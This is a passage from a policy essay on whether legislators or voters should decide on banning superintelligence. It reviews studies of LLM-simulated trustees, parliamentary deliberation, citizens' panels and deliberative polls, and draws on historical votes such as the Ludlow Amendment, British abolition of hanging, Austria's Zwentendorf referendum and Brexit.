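where *u*₀ is the score for the first five years and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The trustee chose the option with the higher total. Suppose that a no vote scores 50 in every period, while a yes vote scores 30 at first and gains 10 points each period until it reaches 80. With *α* at 1, yes wins by 330 to 300. With *α* at 0.5, no wins by about 98 to 77. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

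On five questions where experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees who gave the future heavy weight usually moved toward the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions was 75 percent among delegates and almost 100 percent among these trustees. On contested questions, such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees moved toward the answers the model gave when it had no instructions about whom to represent.

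| Contested questions | Delegate agrees with the model's own view | Long-term trustee agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |

Having a trustee mostly disadvantaged people who disagreed with it. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles changed far more than those for Democratic ones, because the models' own views were closer to the Democrats'. Votes on behalf of low-income people also changed more than those for high-income people.

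Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees bring votes closer to expert opinion but also add their own bias. These may be the same effect. On every question with an expert consensus, each model's own view already agreed with the experts, so a trustee that only drifted toward its own opinion would have produced both results. To separate the two, researchers would need questions on which the model's own view was wrong but the evidence available to it was good.

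The study provides evidence about this trade-off but not about how legislators behave, since a model has no seat to lose, no donors and no constituents contacting it. The voters were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. The pattern is still a useful warning for votes on superintelligence. Experts disagree about its danger, so such a vote resembles the study's contested questions, where judging someone's long-term interest left a lot of room for the trustee's own opinions. A human trustee who sincerely asks what is best for constituents could also let their own opinions shape the answer without noticing.

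### When the stakes are far higher

An experiment in which the losers might die would be unethical, so the best available evidence compares issues that people consider more and less important. Towfigh and colleagues surveyed 613 people in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate in March 2011, shortly before a state election and just after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Respondents read about decisions on nuclear energy, school graduation and religious education. A random draw determined whether the decision came from a party, parliament, an expert committee or a direct vote.

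Overall, people accepted direct votes about as readily as decisions by parties or parliament. The difference depended on how important each person considered the issue. With *I* as importance from 1 to 5, the estimated advantage of a direct vote, on a five-point scale of acceptance, was

0.101*I* − 0.306.

A direct vote lowered acceptance by about 0.2 points on the issues respondents rated least important and raised it by about 0.2 on those they rated most important. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded everyone who fully agreed with the decision, so it wasn't caused by people who got the outcome they wanted. But even on the most important issues, the increase was only about a twelfth of the difference in acceptance between people who completely agreed with the outcome and people who completely disagreed. Because respondents rated importance themselves, it wasn't randomly assigned,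 and people who care a lot about nuclear energy may differ from others in ways that affect their view of referendums.

Some earlier research points the other way. Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which procedures stopped mattering when the issue was important to people. They also cite Linda Skitka's argument that people with strong moral convictions about an outcome care little about the procedure that produced it. But Earle and Siegrist varied only whether experts consulted the public. People could reasonably be unmoved by a consultation on a grave decision and still want a vote. A referendum on superintelligence would probably be somewhat more acceptable to the losers than a vote in Congress, but it would be reckless to extrapolate the linear relationship in a German survey to a risk of extinction.

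Average acceptance would also matter less than it does for a school rule. A ban works only if the few organizations able to build superintelligence obey it, so a referendum that made millions of voters slightly more content would achieve little if one of those organizations moved its work abroad. If the ban were rejected, some of the losers would believe that the winners had put their children's lives at risk. Even if only 1 percent of American adults refused to accept that result, they would number more than two million, and some might consider sabotaging a data center self-defense.

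## Studies of how legislators, voters and citizens' panels deliberate

Burke's case for the trustee depends on the claim that legislators hear the arguments before they decide and voters don't. Experiments on whether people accept decisions can't test that claim, because people may accept a careless decision and reject a careful one. Political scientists have tested it by scoring speeches in parliaments, asking voters leaving the polls what they knew, and studying citizens' panels, in which ordinary people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and report their conclusions.

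### Scoring speeches in parliament

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, which measures how close a debate comes to Habermas's ideal, in which people give reasons, respect each other and are willing to change their minds. Coders read a transcript speech by speech and score every part that makes a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't be decided.

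| What coders score | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | An interruption disturbs the speaker | The speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | No reason | At least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | Interests of particular groups | The common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
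| Respect for others' demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | The speaker ignores them | The speaker values them |
| Constructive politics | The speaker sticks to a position | The speaker proposes a compromise on the matter at hand |

A justification is complete if the speaker explains how the proposal would lead to the result. For example, a senator who says "ban superintelligence, for our children's sake" gives a reason but doesn't explain how a ban would protect children. The senator could explain this by adding that nobody knows how to switch off a system that outwits its operators.

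Two of the researchers tried the index on a five-hour House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5 percent, but on only 73 percent of those about the level of justification, which takes more interpretation. All 56 speeches got the lowest score for constructive politics. Members from both sides gave reasons, sometimes sarcastically, and ended with the same positions they had started with. The debate was very different from the assembly Burke described, but the members were discussing the government's general priorities, so they had no bill to compromise on.

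Legislators' behavior in debate varies widely. In *Deliberative Politics in Action*, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues describe one legislator who withdrew his proposal to keep the peace between language groups, and a German legislator who interrupted an abortion debate with "You deserve a slap in the face for that!"

The index measures how people argue, not whether they are right. A senator could cite two fabricated safety tests, explain carefully how each supports the claim that superintelligence would be harmless, praise the other side's concerns and score near the top. Coders also ignore sincerity, since they can't observe what a speaker believes. A high score therefore doesn't show that a legislature decided well, though a low score is decent evidence that it reasoned badly.

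### Public debate, closed committees and party discipline

Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues (2005), in *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures*, studied several national legislatures and found better deliberation in second chambers, in presidential systems, in countries where parties share power, behind closed doors, and on issues that divide the parties less. Respect improved most. Bächtiger and Beste (2017), in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians*, add low party discipline to these conditions. That makes sense, because members who must vote as their leaders say can't act on a good argument from the other side and have little reason to listen for one.

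Bächtiger and Beste report that legislators justify their positions more fully in public but show each other more respect in private. Bächtiger and Lindell compared debates in Switzerland, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom with those in a closed Swiss committee working on a constitutional article about languages and at Europolis, a 2009 meeting in Brussels where citizens from across the European Union discussed immigration.

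| Setting | Speeches scored | Two or more complete justifications | Explicit respect | Disrespect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four countries' parliaments | 4,805 | 39% | 12% | 24% |
| Closed Swiss committee | 158 | 53% | 26% | 10% |
| Citizens at Europolis | 943 | 10% | 16% | 4% |

The Swiss committee did well at both giving reasons and showing respect, but Bächtiger and Lindell picked it as a best case. Its members disagreed relatively little and wanted a text that every language group could accept. A congressional committee on superintelligence would probably have neither advantage.

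Legislators gave two complete justifications about four times as often as citizens did, which supports the trustee's claim to reason more thoroughly. Some of that gap must come from preparation, since members often read speeches written by their staff, while citizens improvise. Citizens were also much less likely to be rude. Thorough reasons matter more for finding out which side has the better evidence, but respect may matter just as much for settling how much risk everybody will accept.

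A legislature could debate a bill on superintelligence in both closed and public sessions. In a closed session, a senator could admit to being persuaded by the other side without opponents using the admission in an attack ad. The public debate would then have to provide the explanation Pitkin wanted. Bächtiger and Beste favor this division of labor, but they take seriously the political scientist Gerry Mackie's warning that the arrangements that improve discussion also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame. They also doubt that a second chamber can add much deliberation in the United States, where party conflict dominates the whole system.

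### Endorsements as shortcuts for voters

Few people would read technical reports before a referendum on superintelligence. The rest might still vote as they would have after reading them, if someone they had good reason to trust told them which side to take.

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, tested this idea on five competing insurance initiatives that Californians voted on in 1988, after campaigns that cost more than $80 million. Lupia surveyed people who had just voted and compared those who knew a lot about the measures with those who knew little. Poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed ones, with a gap of less than 3 percentage points on every initiative. For poorly informed voters who didn't know the industry's position, the gap ranged from 8 to 49 points.

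The result is weaker than it looks, because Lupia's knowledge score counted some blank answers as correct and so probably classified some guessers as well informed. If only the answers voters marked are counted, the gap is 3 to 8 points for those who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who didn't. The shortcut still seems to help a good deal, although voters who bother to learn what an industry wants may differ from others in other ways.

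When should a voter follow advice? Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, presents a model in which the voter must believe that the adviser knows something useful and probably shares the voter's interests. Suppose an adviser knows which of two equally likely options is better for the voter. Let *i* be the probability that their interests agree, in which case the adviser tells the truth. Otherwise the adviser lies. The advice is then right with probability *i*, so it is worth following only if *i* is above one half. Now let *t* be the probability that someone checks the claim and the voter hears the truth instead. What the voter hears is right with probability

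*t* + (1 − *t*)*i*.

If *i* is 0.4, a voter should ignore the adviser. If *t* is also 0.3, the probability rises to 0.58 and listening becomes worthwhile. Fact-checkers and penalties for lying can therefore make even a suspect adviser useful.

Insurance was an easy case because drivers could guess that a measure insurers liked would cost them money. Such cues are harder to use on superintelligence, because many of the people who know most about it work for companies that want to build it, and those companies disagree about regulation. Independent scientists are more likely to share the public's interests, but they may not have seen the strongest systems. Even voters who manage to vote as well-informed people do may choose badly if those people have drawn the wrong conclusions from misleading tests.

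Other studies of California are less encouraging. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins studied Proposition 7, a 2008 renewable energy measure. They too found that voters who remembered an endorsement voted much like those who remembered basic facts, but they stress that endorsements help only under certain conditions. In *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common nor Wisdom*, Burnett and McCubbins looked at three ballot measures and concluded that voters made limited use of endorsements.

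Lupia points out that most legislators also rely on shortcuts for most bills, leaving the fact-finding to committees and their experts, so the case for trustees can't rest on a simple contrast between ignorant voters and informed legislators. A senator who asks a trusted colleague on the Commerce Committee how to vote is doing much the same as a voter who checks where Geoffrey Hinton stands. The senator's shortcut is better, though, because the senator can question the colleague and will learn over the years whether the advice was good.

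### Late swings toward the status quo

*The dynamics of public opinion in direct democracy campaigns* notes that opinion may be more volatile on unfamiliar ballot questions, because people's attitudes are less firmly rooted. Before Britain voted on EU membership in 2016, experts who spoke at a London School of Economics hearing generally agreed that referendum campaigns are often decisive.

In *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums?* (Elections Etc, 2016), Fisher and Renwick tested the common claim that voters reject change against more than 250 national referendums held since 1990. Change won a majority of votes in 69 percent of them, but only 40 percent passed, because many also had to meet further requirements. Support swung toward the status quo between the final polls and the result, but the average swing was small. Leaders' opinions seemed to matter more. Only one of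 these referendums had brought about a change that the sitting prime minister publicly opposed. Britain's vote to leave the European Union, held the day after the article appeared, was the second.

The Canadian political scientist Lawrence LeDuc, writing in The Conversation's *Why did Britain vote for change when so many referendums end*, says that undecided voters often drift late in the campaign toward the status quo "or the less risky option". In most referendums those are the same, as they would be in a referendum on authorizing superintelligence, where both mean refusal. In a referendum on prohibiting it today they would conflict, because the status quo lets companies build it and many people would see a ban as safer. Late deciders could then go either way, and the campaigns would spend their last weeks arguing about which choice was riskier.

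### The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, tries to give voters a brief guide to a ballot measure, written independently of the campaigns. About two dozen randomly selected voters spend several days questioning the campaigns and outside experts about one measure. They then write a one-page statement of key facts and of arguments on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it mails to voters.

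John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues showed the statements to randomly chosen voters who hadn't yet read them. Those voters then answered factual questions about the measures more accurately than voters who hadn't seen a statement. Later work by Kristinn Már and Gastil suggests that people learned from the statements even when the facts were awkward for their party.

Reading a panel's statement could also change votes. In 2010 a panel opposed Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders, by 21 to 3. In an online experiment, about two-thirds of voters who hadn't read the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with about 40 percent of those who had. The measure still passed with 57 percent of the vote, probably in part because many people never opened the pamphlet to the page with the statement.

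A panel can find out fairly easily what a sentencing law would cost. On superintelligence, the most important question would be the probability of losing control, and the experts appearing before the panel would disagree about it. To be honest, the panel would have to report the range of estimates in its statement and identify who held each one. That would still be useful to voters who had heard only one number from an advertisement.

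### Deliberative polls on AI

The Oregon panels are too small to show what the whole public would think. Deliberative polls, devised by James Fishkin of Stanford University, use larger samples.

1. Organizers recruit a random sample of the population and ask for their opinions.
2. Participants receive briefing material that gives the main arguments on each side.
3. They discuss the question in small groups, each with a neutral facilitator, and agree on questions for a panel of experts.
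4. They answer the original questions again in private.
5. Organizers compare any change with the answers of a control group that didn't take part.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that the result is a hypothetical estimate of what the public would think after a good discussion, which most of the public hasn't had. A delegate must therefore decide whether to follow the opinions constituents hold now or the ones they would hold after discussion. The argument from consent favors their current opinions, because being likely to agree to a risk under better conditions isn't the same as consenting to it.

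Researchers have held several deliberative polls on AI. *Science and Technology*, a research page from Stanford's democracy center, CDDRL, describes one by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues on whether public agencies should use AI in decisions such as parole and refugee placement. Participants were more supportive of these uses overall after learning about them. In 2023 and 2024, Meta ran forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries, who discussed topics such as what chatbots should disclose to users. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban note that such polls can increase optimism about AI, and set out to examine how the shift varies between groups.

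The largest recent American example is Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. In 2026 Stanford convened a forum on AI agents, which companies including DoorDash and Microsoft joined, according to Stanford FSI.

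None of these forums was about superintelligence or a pause in AI development. Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* mentions a small discussion group on AI's existential risks, which is closer to the subject. But the group's members were interested volunteers, so their views are weak evidence of public opinion.

Nobody knows whether discussion would make a representative group more or less favorable to superintelligence. It made participants more favorable to AI in public agencies, but they were judging specific tools with benefits they could picture. A fair briefing on superintelligence would have to include the possibility that everyone dies, and in the Bryson Gillette survey the people who knew most about AI were the most opposed.

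Organizers could ask participants before and after the discussion how much risk they expect and how much they would accept. The answers would show whether the discussion had changed their values or their beliefs about the facts.

The average can also hide changes in individual opinions. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that researchers should study whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom, as well as whether it pushes people apart. If 30 opponents of superintelligence became supporters and 30 supporters became opponents, the total on each side would stay the same even though 60 people had changed their minds.

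### Whether organizers can steer a panel

Whoever runs a panel chooses the briefing, the experts and the questions, and small choices can matter. Bächtiger and Beste cite research by Lucio Baccaro and colleagues in which merely asking participants to justify their positions before choosing had major effects on the discussion and its outcome. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll offers a fixed set of options. A panel offered only a permanent ban on superintelligence or building it with safeguards could not recommend a ban that lasts until scientists can show that they can control it, which is roughly what many Americans tell pollsters they want.

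In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation through the big AI companies' chatbots, because no government can reach so many people so quickly. Landemore admits that the result would have limited legitimacy and that AI models' values are often more extreme than the average person's. If time allows, Landemore would add citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. The consultation might be a tolerable way to ask what people want from AI, but it would be a bad way to ask whether the same companies may build superintelligence, since they have a financial interest in the result and could influence both the question and the summary of the answers.

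A legislature could reduce steering by having supporters and opponents approve the briefing together and choose equal numbers of experts. It could also have two organizers run separate panels on the same question, but the panels would need to be fairly large. Two random samples of 200 people would differ by up to about 10 percentage points by chance in 95 percent of cases, so only a larger gap would be strong evidence that an organizer had influenced the result. Two panels of 24 could easily differ by 25 points by chance.

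Confident speakers might also dominate, though Bächtiger and Beste report that the most skilled speakers at Europolis had no more influence than others on their groups' final views, and that well-justified arguments did seem to change opinions. Working-class participants from eastern and southern Europe met the standards of good discussion less often than the rest. Bächtiger and Beste also describe an experiment in Finland in which groups with a facilitator and rules for discussion avoided the drift to extremes seen in groups without them.

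Legislators can be steered too. A committee chair picks the witnesses for a hearing, and lobbyists supply much of the briefing material. Organizers of citizens' panels at least routinely publish their materials, so critics can see what participants read.

### Whether an unelected panel should have any authority

Voters don't elect a citizens' panel and can't vote it out. Selection by lot gives every adult an equal chance of a seat, but for a panel of 200 Americans that chance is less than one in a million. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that panel members reach their conclusions for reasons most voters won't fully appreciate. If the panel's decision were binding, everyone else would have to defer to trustees they hadn't chosen.

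That is a convincing argument against letting a panel decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, but not against letting one advise. Bächtiger and Beste suggest that voters can reasonably use a panel's conclusions as evidence, since its members don't answer to a party or face re-election. Before referendums in British Columbia and Ireland, people who knew more about the citizens' assembly that had proposed a change were more likely to vote for the change. This is only a correlation, and people who follow such assemblies may already have favored reform.

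*How deliberation happens* gives another reason to keep panels advisory. It examined 19 citizen forums and found that participants' reasoning improved in nearly all of them, particularly where organizers first spent time building the group. Without that preparation, a plan for the forum to affect policy directly may have made reasoning worse on complex questions, and superintelligence is among the most complex.

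Governments often ignore the advice of citizens' panels. Bächtiger and Beste quote the political theorist John Dryzek's observation that panels with little or no effect outnumber those with influence. They also cite Canadian research in which the interests of the body that commissioned a panel determined whether anyone acted on its conclusions. Before an authorization vote, a legislature could require every member who intends to vote against a panel's advice to publish a reason. Members would keep their free mandate and voters could still hold them responsible, but ignoring the panel would take some effort and might embarrass them.

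### AI agents that deliberate for people

Panels leave out almost everyone, so some researchers have asked whether software could take part on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment in which 746 Americans helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods in random order: joining a discussion in which all the other members were AI agents, being interviewed by an agent that argued for them, and being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively. Most participants preferred to take part themselves, but they split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans.

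In tests with simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence over the result. If everyone learned this, people discussing superintelligence could compete to have the most stubborn agent. Burke's objection to instructed delegates also applies, because people instruct their agents before the discussion and aren't there to be persuaded. Participants did change their own preferences somewhat less when an agent spoke for them.

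### Constituents in discussion with their own member of Congress

Michael Neblo, Kevin Esterling and David Lazer tested a way for representatives and constituents to deliberate together. In 2006 they arranged online meetings in which 12 members of the House each discussed immigration with small groups of their constituents. In 2008 Senator Carl Levin of Michigan held a larger meeting about the treatment of suspected terrorists. Constituents read a short, neutral briefing, then typed questions, which the member answered live. The researchers randomly decided who was invited to a session, who got only the briefing and who got neither.

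People who took part learned more about the issue than those who didn't. They also moved toward the member's position, trusted the member more and were more likely to vote for the member at the next election. The meetings didn't appeal only to people who already love politics. In related research from 2010, which Anthis and colleagues cite, Neblo's group found that more people were willing to deliberate than political scientists had assumed, and that dissatisfaction with ordinary politics was part of the attraction.

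Neblo, Esterling and Lazer describe a "directly representative democracy" in which members have to defend their reasoning in meetings with constituents who have read something about the question and can answer back. This falls between the trustee and delegate views, because members still make the final decision, as Burke wanted. A member could hold such meetings on superintelligence before announcing a position.

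The experiments mainly measured how members affected constituents, and they don't show that constituents changed how members voted. A member whose campaign the AI industry had funded might be just as persuasive as an honest one, especially on a subject where few in the audience could spot a false claim. An independent expert at each meeting would help. The members had volunteered, so they were probably more comfortable with criticism than their colleagues. The method is also slow. A House member who met 200 different constituents every week for a year would reach about 10,000 people, or between 1 and 2 percent of the district.

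## Cases in which legislatures or voters decided grave and technical questions

Legislatures and electorates have made binding decisions about war, punishment and dangerous technology. Participants in citizens' panels and experiments rarely do, so they don't have to live with a mistake. The five votes in this table are among the best known. They are well known because people fought over them, so they can show what is possible but not what usually happens.

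| Who voted, and on what | What the public wanted | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| US House, January 10, 1938: whether to take up a proposal for referendums on war | About 70% favored such referendums | 188 for, 209 against |
| House of Commons, December 21, 1964: whether to end the death penalty for murder | A majority favored hanging | 355 for, 170 against |
| Austrian voters, November 5, 1978: whether to allow nuclear power | Almost evenly split | 49.5% for, 50.5% against |
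| Swiss voters, June 7, 1998: whether to restrict genetic engineering strictly | Wary of modified food, more open to medical uses | 33.3% for, 66.7% against |
| House of Commons, February 1, 2017: whether to begin leaving the European Union | 51.9% had voted to leave | 498 for, 114 against |

### The Ludlow Amendment

Louis Ludlow, a Democratic congressman from Indianapolis, proposed in January 1935 that a declaration of war should take effect only if voters confirmed it in a national referendum, unless an enemy had attacked or invaded the United States. His proposal is the closest American precedent for a rule that nobody may build superintelligence until both Congress and the voters agree. Griffin's *Louis Ludlow and the War Referendum Crusade, 1935-1941* reports that 75 percent of Americans favored a referendum before war in November 1935, 71 percent in September 1936 and 73 percent in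 October 1937.

The House Judiciary Committee kept the proposal off the floor for three years. Ludlow circulated a discharge petition, which supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill could also use, and collected the last of 218 signatures in December 1937, two days after Japanese aircraft attacked an American gunboat in China. President Roosevelt then had James Farley, who chaired the Democratic National Committee, telephone Democratic members. When the House voted in January, 54 of the 218 signers, including Lyndon Johnson, opposed the motion to bring the proposal to the floor. The motion would have passed if eleven opponents had switched sides.

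The House allowed 20 minutes for debate. According to the Congressional Record (1938), Speaker William Bankhead admitted that there was "great temporary sentiment" for the amendment but called it an attack on representative democracy. He also read out a letter in which Roosevelt wrote that the amendment would "cripple any President" in foreign affairs. Hamilton Fish, a New York Republican, answered with the argument from consent, that the people who would do the fighting and dying should decide.

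Bankhead called the sentiment temporary, making Madison's case for resisting a passing mood, but support had hardly changed in two years. It was still 68 percent in October 1938, but fell to about half after Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. The next month, the Senate rejected a similar proposal by 73 votes to 17. A shock could change opinion on superintelligence just as fast.

Even a large and lasting majority in the polls, then, may not persuade legislators to share a power that the president wants them to keep. Fish had threatened to carry the fight into every congressional primary and election, but by May 1938 a colleague of Ludlow's who wrote to supporters found almost no interest left. The roll call is weaker evidence of what members thought of the amendment itself, because the motion would only have brought it up for debate. The amendment needed two-thirds of both chambers,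 and some members may have wanted to debate it even though they disliked it.

Ludlow's exception for an attack would be hard to adapt to superintelligence. Everyone could see that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, and Ludlow voted for war the next day. A law requiring a referendum on superintelligence would probably need a similar exception in case a rival state was about to build it. But the evidence for that would be secret, and a president who wanted to avoid a referendum could announce that the rival was close.

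### Britain's abolition of the death penalty

The House of Commons voted 355 to 170 to approve in principle the abolition of hanging for murder, according to Hansard's *Murder (Abolition Of Death Penalty) Bill* (1965). Party leaders let members vote as they liked. Sydney Silverman, the Labour member who introduced the bill, cited Burke and said that Britain did not govern itself by referendum or Gallup poll (Hansard, 1964). He asked members to imagine a man they knew it would be wrong to kill, and a public demanding his death.

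Twitchell (2009), in *The Politics of the Rope*, reports that polls showed large majorities for hanging throughout the campaign to end it, including in 1964 and 1965. Homans, in *Swinging Sixties*, and Wright (2014), in *A barbarous penalty which the community has no right to exact*, also describe consistent public opposition to abolition. The legislators who acted as trustees and voted for abolition therefore clearly went against public opinion, and they prevailed.

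Voters hardly punished MPs for abolishing hanging. At the 1966 election Patrick Downey, the uncle of a murdered child, stood against Silverman on a promise to bring it back. Downey won about 5,000 votes, a remarkable number for an independent, but Silverman kept the seat. Twitchell finds no sign that the Labour Party suffered significantly.

The 1965 act suspended hanging for five years, after which the old law would return unless both houses voted to make abolition permanent. The Sunday Post's *Hanging outlawed to cheers in Commons* reports that the Commons did so in December 1969, by 343 votes to 185, after a Conservative member presented a petition to restore hanging with a claimed million signatures. Time's *Britain Sacking the Hangman* quotes the Home Secretary, James Callaghan, saying that Parliament sometimes "has to act in advance of public opinion and give a lead".

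If Parliament changed public opinion on hanging, it did so slowly. In July 1983, when the Commons again refused to restore hanging, a Gallup poll found 77 percent in favor of it for terrorist killings (The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain recoils from using the rope*). The Conversation's *Support for the death penalty drops to lowest recorded level in Britain* reports that the share who thought death the right penalty for some crimes fell from 74 percent in 1986 to 57 percent in 1999 and later to 48 percent. The two surveys asked different questions, and nobody can say how much of the decline Parliament caused.

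Legislators can evidently defy a lasting majority on a matter of life and death and keep their seats, as British MPs did when they suspended hanging in 1965. But Britain had been executing only about two people a year, so most voters had little personal reason to change their vote over it. The MPs were also stopping the state from doing something irreversible, and they did it for a five-year trial period with a second vote at the end. Congress could ban superintelligence on the same terms if the public wanted it built. It couldn't authorize superintelligence for a trial period with the same confidence, because a vote five years later might not undo the result.

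### Austria's finished nuclear plant

Austria's parliament voted unanimously to build a nuclear plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, in 1972. In 1976 the government started a campaign to teach citizens about the plant's benefits and safety. The campaign set off a public argument instead, and by 1977 large crowds were demonstrating against the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's government then let voters decide whether to approve a law allowing nuclear power.

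The plant was ready to start when 1,606,777 people voted no and 1,576,709 voted yes, on a turnout of 64 percent. The gap was 30,068 votes, so the plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had switched from no to yes. In December parliament banned nuclear power, and Zwentendorf has never produced any. Some politicians tried to reverse the ban, but their efforts faded after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

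Some people probably voted no because they opposed Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if the law failed. The gap was so small that it is impossible to tell whether most voters rejected nuclear power itself. Kreisky stayed on and won the next election with a larger majority. If an American president campaigned hard for one side in a referendum on superintelligence, many people would likewise vote for or against the president.

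The losing side obeyed, which is impressive given that the government had spent billions of schillings on the plant and lost by one percentage point. Parliament turned the result into law within six weeks. Compliance was fairly easy to check, however, because nobody can hide a nuclear power station or quickly move it abroad. An AI company that lost a referendum could copy its software to another country.

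Austrians could also safely wait to vote until the plant was finished, because a reactor is not dangerous before it is started. A superintelligent system might become dangerous during training or testing, before its release, so a referendum held as late as Austria's could come too late.

### Swiss voters and genetic engineering

The Swiss voted in 1998 on an initiative to ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Its supporters had submitted their signatures in 1993, so the country had almost five years to debate it. The government and parliament recommended rejecting it. Drug companies and universities warned that the initiative would stop medical research that relied on modified mice, and scientists marched against it.

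Two-thirds of voters, and a majority in every canton, rejected the initiative on a turnout of about 41 percent. Comparisons of roll calls with referendum results show that Swiss legislators often vote differently from their constituents, but the two groups agreed on this initiative. Parliament later passed a detailed law on genetic engineering. Then, in November 2005, 55.7 percent of voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has since extended several times.

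The two votes suggest that ordinary people can distinguish between uses of a technology if they can vote on them separately. The 1998 initiative covered laboratories as well as fields and lost heavily, while the 2005 initiative covered only farming and passed. Opinion may also have changed in the seven years between them. The Sanders-Casar bill also covers much more than its main target, so a referendum on the whole bill could fail even if most voters wanted to ban superintelligence.

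It is less certain how much the campaign taught people. Industry had far more money than the initiative's supporters, and fear of losing jobs and treatments may have mattered as much as the scientific arguments. The Swiss vote on national questions several times a year, so they have more practice than Americans, who have never held a national referendum.

### Brexit and the members who voted against their own judgment

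The British referendum of June 2016 on leaving the European Union was not legally binding. In January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's authority to begin leaving, so members of Parliament had to decide whether to follow the result. About 480 of the 650 had supported remaining and about 160 had supported leaving. The bill granting that authority passed its main vote by 498 to 114. Even if every supporter of leaving voted for it, more than 300 members who had supported remaining must have too.

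They were acting as delegates, but of the nation more than of their own districts. The political scientist Chris Hanretty estimated that a little over 400 constituencies had voted to leave, so at least about 80 of the bill's supporters represented places that had voted to remain. Kenneth Clarke, the only Conservative to oppose the bill in that vote, invoked Burke, although most of his constituents probably agreed with him about remaining. Calling him a trustee hides that agreement, so Rehfeld's distinction between whose judgment a member follows and whose good a member seeks is useful here.

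An advisory referendum can therefore bind legislators in practice. But before the vote the government sent every household a leaflet promising to "implement what you decide", and afterwards both main parties ordered their members to support the bill. Without the promise and the party discipline, more members might have followed their own judgment. A member who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would also have a much stronger reason to resist a referendum result than one who expected the result to slow economic growth.

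The referendum settled that Britain would leave the European Union but not on what terms. In 2019 the Commons rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times, and on one evening in March it voted on eight alternatives without a majority for any of them. Britain left in January 2020. A vote to forbid superintelligence could lead to a similar deadlock over definitions, inspections and penalties while companies kept developing it.

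### Frazier's advisory referendum on AI

In *A National Advisory Referendum on AI?* (2024), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that Congress should hold a nonbinding national vote on several questions about AI before it legislates. People could answer by mail or online. Frazier relies on the Constitution's Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress use implied powers that help it exercise its listed ones, such as regulating commerce between the states. On this view, Congress may ask voters what they want when preparing a law on commerce. A binding referendum would almost certainly need a constitutional amendment, like the one Ludlow proposed, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws.

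Members of Congress have considered advisory votes before. They debated one on joining the League of Nations. Charles Gubser proposed a yearly national opinion poll in 1964, and Richard Gephardt proposed a vote on three issues every two years in 1980. (Frazier describes Gephardt as House majority leader at the time, a post he did not hold until 1989.) None of these proposals became law, so no court has ruled on Frazier's legal argument.

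Frazier expects a national vote to have three benefits. It would show what the whole country thinks, so that one large state such as California does not set AI policy for everyone. It would give people a reason to learn about AI and discuss it. It would also stop Congress from passing laws that depart from public opinion and have irreversible effects.

The first benefit applies strongly to superintelligence, because a state that banned it alone would mostly push the work elsewhere. The second is plausible, though how much people learned would depend on who paid for the campaign. The third fits badly. Frazier worries that Congress will act rashly, but building superintelligence is legal today, so the irreversible mistake could happen without Congress passing anything.

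Frazier prefers a formal vote to a poll because polls had not moved Congress, while a vote would create political pressure and give AI companies and safety groups a reason to explain themselves to voters. The cases support this. The House shelved Ludlow's referendum even though polls showed about 70 percent support for it. Hundreds of British legislators did something they had opposed because 52 percent of voters had backed it in an official vote.

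But a good poll has a representative sample, which an optional online ballot lacks. Suppose 60 percent of adults oppose superintelligence and 40 percent support it. If 10 percent of opponents and 20 percent of supporters vote, supporters win by 57 percent to 43. A ballot held alongside a general election would have higher turnout, which would probably reduce this problem. However, states run those elections, so Congress might need their cooperation to add a question.

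### Wording a question on superintelligence

Frazier recommends asking about people's work, data and communities, but doesn't propose a question on superintelligence. A simple one might be, "Should federal law forbid anyone to build AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks?"

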